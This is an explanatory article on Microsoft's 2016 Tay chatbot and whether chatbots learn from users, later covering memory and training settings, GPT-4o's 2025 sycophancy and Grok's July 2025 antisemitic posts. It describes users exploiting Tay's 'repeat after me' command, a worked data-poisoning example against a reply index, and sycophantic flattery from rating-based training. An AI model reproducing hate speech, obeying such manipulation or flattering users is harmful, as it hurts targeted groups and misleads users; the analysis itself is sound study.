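# Microsoft's Tay chatbot: what it learned from users in 2016, and the belief that chatbots learn from every conversation

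## Tay's launch and withdrawal, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot (a program that holds conversations in text), on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later. In those hours, users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, including Holocaust denial and a call for genocide. The usual short account is that Tay learned all this from the public, but it is hard to settle how far that is true because Microsoft never published Tay's code or logs. Outsiders have had to work from tweets, screenshots and the company's statements.

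### Chatbots in 2016 and what "learning from users" can mean

Chatbots had existed since at least the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, which picked out keywords in a message and applied a rule to turn the message into a question. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) divides the chatbots of its time into programs that select a reply from prepared patterns and newer ones that use machine learning, where software derives its behaviour from a body of data. A retrieval-based chatbot searches a stored collection of earlier messages and replies and picks one as its answer. Other chatbots compose a reply with a neural network, whose responses depend on numbers called weights. Training sets the weights from a body of data before the model goes into use, and they stay the same afterwards unless someone trains the model again. Programmers could also add rule-based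 commands to any of these designs, which are hand-written instructions that make the chatbot give a fixed kind of response to a certain phrase.

When people say that a chatbot "learned from its users", they may mean any of four things. The simplest is that it repeats words on command. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a blog post by Davi Ottenheimer, describes how users did this with Tay. A user sent the phrase "repeat after me", Tay agreed to do its best, and Tay then posted whatever sentence the user sent next. The user could take a screenshot of only that last post, which made the sentence look like Tay's own. Such an exchange need not affect what the chatbot writes to anyone else.

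A chatbot may also use what a person said earlier in the same chat. Current language models can do this because the text they receive when writing a reply, called the context, includes the conversation so far. Some products also have a memory feature that saves notes or past chats and adds them to the context of that user's later chats, without changing the replies other users get.

In the two remaining meanings, one user's messages can affect the replies other people get. An operator can store users' messages and reuse them, for instance by adding them to an index, so that one user's sentence appears in a reply to another. Or the developers can train the model again on users' conversations, which changes its weights. Either would be live learning, a change in how the system answers everyone, if it happened within minutes or hours while the system was in use. Data poisoning is when users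 exploit live learning by feeding in harmful material, so that the system later reproduces it or behaves differently.

### What Microsoft released

Microsoft's Technology and Research group developed Tay with the team behind the company's search engine, Bing. Tay had the persona of a 19-year-old American girl, and Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24, whom the company called "the dominant users of mobile social chat services" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). People could talk to it on Twitter and on two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe. It also had profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, but did not reply to anyone there.

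Kati London, the Microsoft researcher who led the work on Tay, told BuzzFeed News that it was "really designed to be entertainment." A BuzzFeed News reporter who had a week with Tay before the launch found it funny and often hard to follow. It won a round of the party game Two Truths and a Lie, but in group chats it lost track of who was speaking to whom. A handful of improvisational comedians, whom Microsoft declined to name, had helped write its material. Microsoft was also trying out an idea from China, where its XiaoIce chatbot had drawn a very large audience.

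Microsoft made its well-known promise on Tay's website, tay.ai, where it wrote that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so the experience would be more personalized for the person chatting. London told BuzzFeed News that Tay would get smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". When the reporter asked how, London called it part of the "special sauce". Read closely, both statements are about Tay adapting to one user. They don't commit Microsoft to a system that changes its answers to everyone by the hour, though a reader could easily take them that way.

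Tay's main source was anonymized public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", according to the website's About page, as quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*. Microsoft did not say which data. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reported that Tay would keep a user's nickname, gender, favorite food, ZIP code and relationship status if the user supplied them. Users could delete this profile. The website's privacy text, which Windows Central reproduced, said that Microsoft might keep anonymized conversations for up to a year "to help improve the service".

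The site described something close to what is now called a memory feature, plus a store of conversations for improving the chatbot later. Such a store could be used for training, for an index, or simply for engineers to read. The site gave no timetable for any of these uses.

### The day on Twitter

Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, puts Tay's first tweet, a greeting to the world, at 8:14 am but gives no time zone. TechCabal, a Nigerian technology site, put the tweet at 1:14 pm Nigerian time in *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), which was 8:14 am on the US East Coast. The time of the last tweet can be calculated from its ID number, because Twitter built the time of posting into each tweet's ID. The ID in a link preserved by Innovation Village works out at 12:20 am Eastern on 24 March, sixteen hours and six minutes after the first tweet.

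The best chronology of the hours between Tay's launch and withdrawal comes from Russell Thomas, a security data scientist who went through tweets and message-board threads that week and wrote them up on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Much of his material came from /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users were known for provocation and organized pranks. Thomas, who does not name the time zone, puts the first /pol/ thread about Tay at 11:00, the discovery of "repeat after me" at about 16:50, and the posting of instructions on /pol/ at 16:55.

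Know Your Meme dates a /pol/ post announcing Tay to about 2 pm Eastern. If that post opened the thread that Thomas calls the first, the time he gives is in Pacific time, three hours behind Eastern. This is a fairly safe inference, and he marks the updates to his article "PDT".

| Eastern time | Pacific time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March, 8:14 am | 5:14 am | First tweet | Know Your Meme; TechCabal |
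| 2:00 pm | 11:00 am | First thread on /pol/ | Exploring Possibility Space; Know Your Meme |
| about 7:50 pm | about 4:50 pm | A user finds "repeat after me" | Exploring Possibility Space, if Pacific |
| 7:55 pm | 4:55 pm | Instructions appear on /pol/ | Exploring Possibility Space, if Pacific |
| 24 March, 12:20 am | 23 March, 9:20 pm | Last tweet | ID number of the tweet |

If the times are Pacific, Tay had been talking to the public for more than eleven and a half hours before anyone posted instructions for the command, and those instructions circulated for less than four and a half hours before the shutdown. The command would then not explain offensive tweets from the afternoon, unless users whom Thomas did not find had discovered it earlier.

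The /pol/ thread was busy that afternoon. It drew 315 replies, and its readers posted screenshots of what they had got Tay to say on all three platforms. According to a later account in IEEE Spectrum, held by the AI Incident Database, the original post urged people to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. But Thomas, who read the threads, thought people were trolling Tay more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked, until the command turned up in the evening.

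BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* includes an exchange in which a user tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then used the "repeat after me" command to get Tay to make the remark. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, but whatever produced the polite refusal evidently did not stop the repetition.

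Users also abused Tay's photo-captioning feature, which they could do without Tay learning anything. Tay could find a face in a photograph, circle it and post a caption over it, and Microsoft had encouraged people to send selfies for "fun but honest comments". People sent it photographs of Hitler. According to *TayAndYou*, a post on the blog Smerity.com, the feature had only a small number of captions, so users could easily game it by sending an unsuitable face and waiting for a flattering caption.

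Tay gave prepared answers on certain subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions one, the death of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014. Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game world, seems to have been another. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that Tay sent almost identical replies condemning Gamergate, after an earlier tweet that appeared to approve of it. The newspaper took this as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in during the day. Thomas attributed the same kind of reply to a rule against trolling, one of several that bypassed the rest of the system. Nobody outside Microsoft can check which explanation is right. Know Your Meme goes further and says the company altered Tay's "learning capabilities" that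 day, but this is an outsider's guess.

By late evening Tay was posting too fast for any editor to follow. An archive of its tweets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, includes at least five sent in a single second at 9:47 pm Eastern, each to a different user. Some were clearly stock lines, and a few of these advertised learning, such as "The more I talk to humans the more I learn", which had a trending hashtag attached. The archive has a close variant from the same minute, "Talking with humans is my only way to learn". Users who received these tweets were told, under Microsoft's name, that Tay was learning from the conversation, but stock lines are very weak evidence of how the software worked.

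Tay's last tweet said that humans needed sleep now. Microsoft put a banner on Tay's homepage saying that Tay was "going offline for a while to absorb it all", according to eWeek. Staff spent hours deleting the worst tweets and were still deleting them the next morning, when one disappeared while a Washington Post reporter was writing about it.

### How many tweets

The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), published on 24 March, reported more than 96,000 tweets, and most press reports have a similar number. Neff and Nagy give about 93,000 tweets and 189,000 followers by the end of April. Deletions are the obvious reason for the lower figure, although neither Microsoft nor Neff and Nagy say so. The account also sent more than 4,200 further tweets on 30 March, so about 7,000 others must have been deleted if those stayed up, or about 3,000 if Microsoft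 removed them as well. Neither total measures how much of Tay's output was offensive, since nobody outside Microsoft knows what it deleted.

Tay posted 96,000 tweets in sixteen hours, about 100 a minute. The notorious ones that newspapers printed were a tiny fraction of these, and were mostly chosen by the people who had provoked them.

### Microsoft's explanations and the accidental return

Microsoft explained the failure three times in two days, and its explanation changed. In the first statement, which The Verge added to its article on the morning of 24 March, Microsoft called Tay "a machine learning project" and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". This presented the offensive tweets as a by-product of learning. In a second statement, included in an NPR report that Public Radio Tulsa carried as *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet*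 (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". It declined to describe the algorithm to NPR.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" and took full responsibility for not having foreseen what happened. According to Lee, his team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Twitter then seemed the logical place to reach many users, and the team expected more interaction to make the AI "better and better". Instead, Lee wrote, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

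Lee did not say what the oversight was, and his apology is compatible with several accounts of the failure, perhaps deliberately. A vulnerability open to a specific attack sounds more like the repeat command than like gradual corruption through conversation. But he also wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which sounds more like gradual corruption. His mention of offensive images as well as words suggests that more than one function was involved.

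Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent, but the account came back online by mistake five days later, at about 3 am Eastern on 30 March. For about fifteen minutes, it sent "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second into the feeds of its followers, who numbered over 200,000 according to Fortune (2016). Microsoft said staff had "inadvertently activated" Tay on Twitter during testing, as quoted by Hill in *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return*.

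Thomas at first thought someone had hacked the account. The new tweets looked nothing like the old ones, and the last was an image of binary code that spelled out a schoolyard insult. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* offered a more mundane guess, that the message was an automatic reply to people who wrote too often, and that Tay had sent it to itself and then replied to its own reply. That explanation fits both the wording of the message and Microsoft's statement. If it is right, the episode was a fault in a fixed response, and no user taught Tay anything.

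Microsoft took Tay offline again, and it never returned to the public. Microsoft also made the account private, which made most of the evidence inaccessible. In *TayTweets Dataset*, an April exchange on a mailing list for internet researchers, Heinz (2016) reported that the usual collection tools could not reach the tweets, if they still existed. Another member of the list could offer only a set of snapshots on Archive.org.

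## How much Tay learned from its users

Tay's code is unpublished and most of its tweets are unavailable, so the best public guide to how it worked is a description of XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. Neff and Nagy write that Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce, and that both programs could store conversations, search them and rank the possible answers. They say they do not set out to show Tay's inner workings, and their technical details come largely from an article about XiaoIce, so their account is not independent evidence of Tay's design. But Microsoft staff have described XiaoIce in some depth, and their description shows how a chatbot can pick up abuse from its users without any training.

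### XiaoIce's design

Two months before Tay's launch, Yongdong Wang, who led the Microsoft group behind XiaoIce, explained the basic idea behind that chatbot in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016). He reasoned that when two people chat, a similar conversation may already have taken place somewhere, and the program just has to find it. His team therefore built XiaoIce on top of the Bing search engine. A month before Wang's article, China Daily's *Hello, is it me you're looking for?* (2015) had likewise reported that XiaoIce looked for similar questions in Bing's data and picked a fitting answer from those people had given online.

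*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), by four Microsoft employees, gives the fullest account. XiaoIce's core chat starts from a database of messages paired with replies. Some pairs came from social networks, forums, bulletin boards and news comments, and others from XiaoIce's own chats with its users, which Microsoft began collecting after the launch in May 2014. Software then removes personal information, garbled text, spelling mistakes and inappropriate content, and keeps only replies that suit XiaoIce's persona, an 18-year-old girl.

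Microsoft indexed the remaining pairs with Lucene, a free search program. When a user writes a message, XiaoIce searches the index by keyword and by meaning and retrieves up to 400 candidate replies. A separate ranking model, trained on examples that people graded, scores how well each candidate fits the message, the conversation so far and the persona. XiaoIce then picks at random among the candidates that score above a set threshold, so the same question can get different answers. If no candidate qualifies or the message contains improper content, XiaoIce uses a reply an editor wrote in advance.

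By May 2018 XiaoIce's chats with users had supplied more than 30 billion pairs, and the program took 70% of its replies from its own past conversations. Wang's figure for January 2016, 26%, is the share of data in the core chat software that came from XiaoIce's conversations with people, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. He wrote that XiaoIce had entered a "self-learning" loop. The loop does not require changing any weights, because the program improves by having more replies to choose from.

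Applying this to Tay is an inference, but the dates support it. Zhou and colleagues list XiaoIce's core chat as retrieval-based from the first version. They list neural generation of replies only from August 2017, seventeen months after Tay's release. When they tested the neural generator on its own, human judges gave the lowest of three ratings to 66.6% of its replies, against 35.0% of those from retrieval. A Microsoft team that wanted a presentable chatbot in early 2016 had good reason to choose retrieval.

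About two weeks before Tay's launch, Fortune (2016) reported that XiaoIce ran on deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. This is compatible with a retrieval-based design, since a retrieval-based chatbot can use neural networks to compare messages and rank candidate replies, as XiaoIce did by 2018.

Other details fit Tay less well. The list of XiaoIce's versions shows no United States launch before August 2016, so it leaves Tay out. The filter described in the 2018 paper relies on a module for reading users' moods and intentions that Microsoft released in July 2018, so Tay's filter cannot have been quite the same. Nobody outside the company knows how good Tay's filter was.

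### What users could do to an index

Suppose that Tay did answer from an index, that users' messages were added to it during the day, and that no filter stopped them. Someone asks Tay what it thinks of a certain group of people. Eight ordinary replies score above the threshold, and Tay returns one of them at random. A few users then get an abusive answer to that question into the index 24 times, and the software keeps every copy. Now 32 replies score above the threshold, so the next person who asks the question has a 24 in 32, or 75%, chance of getting the abuse, without having done anything to provoke it. This would be live learning even though no weights had changed, and the users who supplied the 24 copies would have carried out data poisoning.

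The attackers would need to outnumber only the replies to similar messages, because the software would choose only among those. Tay presumably started with a very large amount of text, and one day's messages would be a tiny share of the whole index. But on a question that few people had asked before, two dozen entries could outnumber all the other replies. Keeping only one copy of each reply would weaken the attack, and the abuse would then come up one time in nine, or about 11%.

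The example assumes that new messages entered the index the same day, but the XiaoIce paper does not say how quickly messages were added, even for XiaoIce. Search software can add entries within minutes, but Microsoft could equally have stored the day's conversations for engineers to filter and add weeks later. In that case, Tay's users could not have changed its answers to others before the shutdown.

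### "Repeat after me"

Davi Ottenheimer thought that learning had nothing to do with the abuse. He wrote on flyingpenguin that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets, that the cause was "almost always dictation", and that Microsoft had left a back door open. He asked readers to demand the whole thread behind every offensive tweet, which is good advice because people cropped their screenshots. But he posted only what he called a "small non-random sample" of his evidence, so nobody else can check what proportion of the tweets were dictated.

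Ottenheimer also wrote that The Verge had come to the same conclusion, and quoted its finding that many of the nastiest tweets resulted from copying. He left out the next sentence, quoted by Thomas on Exploring Possibility Space, in which The Verge reported that some of Tay's weirder utterances had "come out unprompted". Thomas also quotes The Guardian, which judged that Tay was mostly repeating people, then added that AI by its nature learns from such interactions. That was a general assumption, not something the newspaper's reporters had observed in Tay.

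If Tay stored the sentences it repeated on command, users could also have taught it through dictation. Thomas originally wrote in his post that dictated text became part of Tay's language system, and that Tay could reuse and remix it in later conversations. At 5:25 pm the same day, he added that he now thought this was wrong. He had searched for cases where Tay reused the text without the command and found none.

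Thomas's correction is good evidence against the strongest version of the story, in which slogans dictated by users soon appeared throughout Tay's conversations. It doesn't rule out occasional reuse, because he had only a few hours and an incomplete set of tweets, and he would probably have missed a sentence that came back in different words. But reuse might be rare even in a system that stored everything. In an index like XiaoIce's, a dictated exchange would most likely be stored as a message paired with an identical reply, so Tay would retrieve it mainly when somebody else wrote much the same thing.

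Thomas was less careful about where the command came from. He first guessed that it was a rule-based command left over from development, because "repeat after me" is an order rather than conversation. After a reader pointed out that older chatbots had similar features, Thomas inferred in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016) that Tay was using the rules of ALICE, a free chatbot library, or of a similar library. He had found a version of ALICE's rules, descended from a 2001 release, with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this".

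Thomas's own test is evidence against a link to ALICE. When he typed "repeat after me" into the standard ALICE, which was available online, it answered with three dots. The version he had found responded to that phrase by refusing to play word games. ALICE echoed text only when it followed "repeat this" in the same message, whereas Tay copied the user's next message. Thomas attributed the difference to changes between versions, but a Microsoft programmer could easily have written Tay's rule from scratch. XiaoIce's design also includes rules that start a special function when a user types a certain phrase. There is a strong case that Tay had a rule-based command but a weak one that it came from ALICE, although Ottenheimer presented Thomas's work as "scientific proof".

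### Replies that nobody dictated

Some offensive replies came without the "repeat after me" command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found this exchange in Google's stored copy of the Twitter thread and accepted that it did not involve the command. Another user asked about the Holocaust, and Tay replied that it was "made up". Thomas warned that many pictures in the press seemed to come from the trolls' own posts and not from full threads, and the same caution applies to the Holocaust reply.

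According to a Future of Life Institute post in the AI Incident Database, Tay began by repeating what trolls told it and soon "learned" to produce replies like these without goading. But the words could also have come from data that Microsoft collected before the launch, so the absence of a command does not show that they came from users that day.

*TayAndYou* argues that most of the Tay replies that drew attention, whether clever or offensive, were near-exact repeats of old text. It shows a seemingly witty reply that duplicates a tweet from a month before. If the argument is right, Tay may have learned nothing while in use. But the post leaves readers to find most of the repeats themselves, and a few matches would not show where Tay's other replies came from. The post also suggests that Tay composed replies with a neural network, which it labels as speculation. A word-for-word repeat of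 a month-old tweet fits retrieval of stored text better, though a neural network can also reproduce text from its training.

The Holocaust reply is easy to explain in this way. Microsoft said it had filtered its public data, but Holocaust denial is common online, and a short denial without swear words would pass a filter for vulgarity. The stored reply could also have been "made up" as an answer to a question about a rumour or a film. A program that matched it to a question about the Holocaust would have produced Holocaust denial by accident.

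The origin of the Gervais reply is harder to determine. Thomas thought Tay had composed it as a new sentence from a large body of text, clumsily linking atheism, totalitarianism and Hitler. Tay may also have retrieved a whole sentence that somebody else wrote, from old data or from a message sent that day.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* that Microsoft had designed Tay to take text from its interactions with users and work it into both personal responses and tweets. He called the process "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words" and thought "learning" was a poor name for it. If he was right, one user's words could reach other people, quite possibly without any change to Tay's weights. He stated this as fact, but he was an outsider and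 did not say how he knew. He ended by hoping that Tay would return and explain the source of each of its tweets, which suggests that he could not trace them himself.

A Wired article, also in the AI Incident Database, includes an argument based on Tay's purpose. Dennis Mortensen, the head of a company that made an AI assistant, pointed out that a chatbot with a fixed store of text could not discuss today's weather or news. This is true, but Tay could have got current material from Bing or a news feed instead of from the people chatting with it.

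### Accounts from inside Microsoft

An anonymous commenter on Thomas's post on Exploring Possibility Space claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft Research in its fairly early stages, and to have left because of the direction the project took. "Tay is a search engine", the commenter wrote, and people could blame it no more than they could blame Google for the result of a googlebomb, a prank in which many people link to a page to push it up the search results. The comment fits the retrieval reading very well, and the comparison hints that outsiders could change what the search returned. But the commenter's claim to have worked on Tay is unverified, and someone who left early might not know what Microsoft released.

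No named member of the team seems to have explained the mechanism in public since Peter Lee's apology. The closest thing to a later company account is a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems that Microsoft released in October 2020 with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced it, and VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks* mentions the "Microsoft Tay poisoning" among the catalogue's case studies. According to the entry on Tay, which Hack Liberty hosts in copy, the chatbot used its interactions with Twitter users "as training data". According to a version from MITRE's later catalogue, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, users skewed Tay's dataset with "repeat after me", and Tay then produced the abuse unprompted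 in conversations with innocent users.

This is a direct claim of live learning. It deserves some weight because the 2020 entry belongs to a catalogue with Microsoft's name on it, and the company was in a position to check. But the 2020 entry's only source is Lee's apology, which is not that specific, and the later version describes Tay doing exactly what Thomas had looked for and failed to find. The entries may be based on conversations with people at Microsoft who knew how Tay worked, or on press reports.

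### What the logs would have to show

Thomas's post includes an example of the kind of proof missing for Tay. A developer on the programmers' forum Hacker News, with the username "bitshepard", described a chatbot that had turned "casually racist" a day or two after going live. The developer looked through its logs and traced its hostility towards Asians to one particularly vitriolic user, so chatbots can evidently pick up abuse from users.

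For Tay's logs to prove that it learned from a user, they would have to show that one person sent certain words after the launch and that Tay later used them in a reply to somebody else, who had neither dictated them nor brought them up earlier in the conversation. The words would also have to be missing from the data Microsoft collected before the launch. A common slogan would therefore prove little, because thousands of people had already posted it, but an odd phrase or unusual misspelling would be much stronger evidence. If Tay had an index, the entry behind the reply should identify the original message and when the software added it. If Microsoft retrained a model during the day, it should have copies of the weights from before and after, and engineers could put the same question to both.

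A rise in offensive tweets would not be enough to show that Tay was learning from its users, because more people were also trying to provoke it. A more useful measure would be the share of users asking ordinary questions who got an offensive reply, hour by hour. That share should have grown after the trolls arrived if Tay was learning live, and should have been about the same from the first morning if the problem came from data collected before the launch.

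## What later chatbots do with users' conversations, 2016 to 2026

Later chatbots are easier to judge than Tay because their makers have described, in papers, help pages and a few apologies, what they do with users' conversations. Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust.

### From Zo to BlenderBot 3

Microsoft launched its next English-language chatbot, Zo, on Kik in December 2016. Zo avoided sensitive subjects, sometimes absurdly. It refused to engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even a friendly one, but would talk about Christianity. Even so, in 2017 it told a BuzzFeed News reporter, in a conversation about healthcare, that the Qur'an was violent. Zo was related to XiaoIce, so Microsoft may have added Zo users' messages to an index over time, as it did with XiaoIce users' messages. This is an inference, and it doesn't show how quickly Microsoft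 would have added them. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, got into trouble over words that people had written before it existed. The start-up Scatter Lab launched it in December 2020 and withdrew it within a month, after it had insulted lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab had built it from private messages that people had sent on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, and then uploaded to an older Scatter Lab app that analysed their relationships. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company in 2021, finding that it had used the messages both for training and as a stock of sentences from which Luda chose its replies. Luda could therefore repeat one person's words to a stranger without learning anything from users after its launch.

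Meta planned for a chatbot to learn from its conversations with the public, but only after they had taken place. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model with 175 billion parameters, internet access and a long-term memory, which Meta put on a public web page. The paper's subtitle calls it an agent that "continually learns", but the plan was to collect data from these conversations, use it for further learning and publish it for other researchers. Under that plan, a rude user in 2022 might have influenced a later version, but would not have changed the parameters of the version they were talking to.

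### One false statement in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that the public library in her town closed in March, and she is wrong.

Her statement stays in the context for the rest of that chat. If she asks for somewhere quiet to work, the chatbot probably won't suggest the library. It may also correct her, especially if it searches the web and finds the opening hours. Either way, her statement affects the replies within seconds but doesn't change the model's weights.

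The memory feature determines whether the claim reaches her next chat. OpenAI introduced one in April 2024, and at first ChatGPT mostly saved notes when a user asked it to, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on past chats without being asked. A 2026 version also revises old notes, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip the user took in July. ChatGPT can also draw on custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

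Claude's memory used to depend on a summary that Anthropic's software updated every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a newer version that saves individual topics during the chat, so the next conversation can use them immediately. It is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans. Gemini can also refer to past chats, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains how eligible users can view and edit a summary of what Gemini has stored about them.

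The chatbot may never record the claim about the library in these notes. OpenAI warns that memory does not retain every detail, and all three companies built the feature mainly for facts about the user. "I work from home now because the library closed" therefore seems more likely to be saved than "the library closed" alone. In ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from, so the user may have to find and delete the note itself.

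Her statement normally has no effect on another user's chat. If a neighbour asks about the library, the chatbot answers from its weights, the neighbour's own context and perhaps a web search. The neighbour could still get the false claim if the first user also posted it online and the search found her post, but the claim would then come from that post rather than from her chat.

The neighbour is also safe from a sudden change in the weights, because companies normally release updates as separate versions. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in about a year. Each involved new training, followed by tests. Most providers release a new model only every few months, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, engineers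 at Cursor, a coding-tool company that does things differently.

Her statement could affect everyone only through a future model. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (version dated 13 March 2026). But training on a conversation doesn't necessarily teach the model to repeat what the user wrote. In reinforcement learning, one of the methods OpenAI uses, the model writes replies to a prompt, the company's software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. If her message were the prompt, the model would practise answering it, and a reply that corrected her might score best. Google has human reviewers judge some of Gemini's replies and suggest better ones, so a reviewer might notice the mistake.

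These safeguards can fail. If she gave a thumbs up to a reply that accepted her claim, and the developers used that rating, training could make the model slightly more likely to accept the claim again. One rating among millions would rarely matter, but it might for a subject like a small-town library, where the rest of the data might contain little to contradict her. Similarly, a few copies could dominate an index on a question that hardly anyone had asked. Even then, the change would arrive with a later version of the model, probably long after she had forgotten the conversation.

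### Training settings in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let people with personal accounts keep ordinary chats out of training, but their settings differ. OpenAI describes its current controls in *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a help page it revises without a fixed date. Anthropic describes its own in *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), and Google last updated its notice on 26 October 2026.

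| Company | Setting that permits training | What the company may still use when it is off | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Improve the model for everyone", on by default for Free, Plus and Pro | Whole conversations that a user rates with a thumbs up or down; some sessions in special-access programs for sensitive work | Policy dated 13 March 2026 |
| Anthropic | "Help Improve our AI models", for Free, Pro and Max | Whole conversations that a user rates; chats flagged for safety review, to train safety models | 16 March 2026 |
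| Google | "Keep activity" | Feedback, together with up to the last 24 hours of chats | 26 October 2026 |

Anthropic's policy changed most. In August 2025 it announced that it would start training on consumer chats if users allowed it. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who don't. The company presented the change as giving people a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) called it a move from opt-in to opt-out, a more useful description for people who never open their settings, because the new terms allowed training unless a user turned it off.

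According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning off the model improvement setting keeps new chats out of future training but does not remove old chats from models already trained or from training that has already begun. When users turn off Google's "Keep activity" setting to opt out of training, their new chats also stop appearing in their saved activity and some connected apps become unavailable. ChatGPT users can opt out of training and keep their history.

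The simplest precaution for a single conversation is a temporary chat, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not use these chats for ordinary model training, and the chats create no memories. The companies may still store them. Google keeps Gemini's for 72 hours, and OpenAI may keep ChatGPT's for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Business customers have separate terms, and OpenAI does not train on their content by default.

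### GPT-4o and users' ratings, April 2025

Training a chatbot on users' reactions can make it sycophantic, or too agreeable, as happened with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the damage, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

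OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked good individually but caused trouble in combination. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and if they rate those replies highly, training makes agreement more likely for everyone, including users who have never rated anything. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse. An earlier OpenAI explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

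As with Tay, users influenced how a chatbot behaved towards other people, testing before the release missed the problem, and the company had to withdraw it within days. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their response more weight than the testers' concerns.

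People had rated replies in the ordinary way, and OpenAI had used those ratings to train GPT-4o before releasing it. Nobody had attacked the model or dictated its flattering replies. Its weights stayed the same while the public used it, so it was not learning live from their conversations. OpenAI could undo the change by going back to an earlier set of weights.

### Grok and the posts in front of it, July 2025

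Grok's failure in July 2025 looked much more like Tay's. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers people in public on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update responsible was live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's whole first run.

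xAI blamed the instructions that Grok received along with users' posts. The update, made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, had accidentally brought back some old ones. Engineers ran experiments on the instructions to find the lines that mattered. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Others told it to be unafraid of offending "politically correct" people and to keep its replies engaging. As a result, xAI wrote, Grok gave too much weight to earlier posts in the same thread, hate speech included, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

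If this is right, Grok was following its context, so one person's hateful post could affect its reply to somebody else in the thread. A reader who saw only the reply might mistake this for learning. The context in a private chat normally comes from one user, but in a public thread it can come from strangers. The influence would end with the thread unless people repeated the same words in another one. Tay's "repeat after me" command had a similar weakness, because each company's own instructions gave users too much control over the bot's next post.

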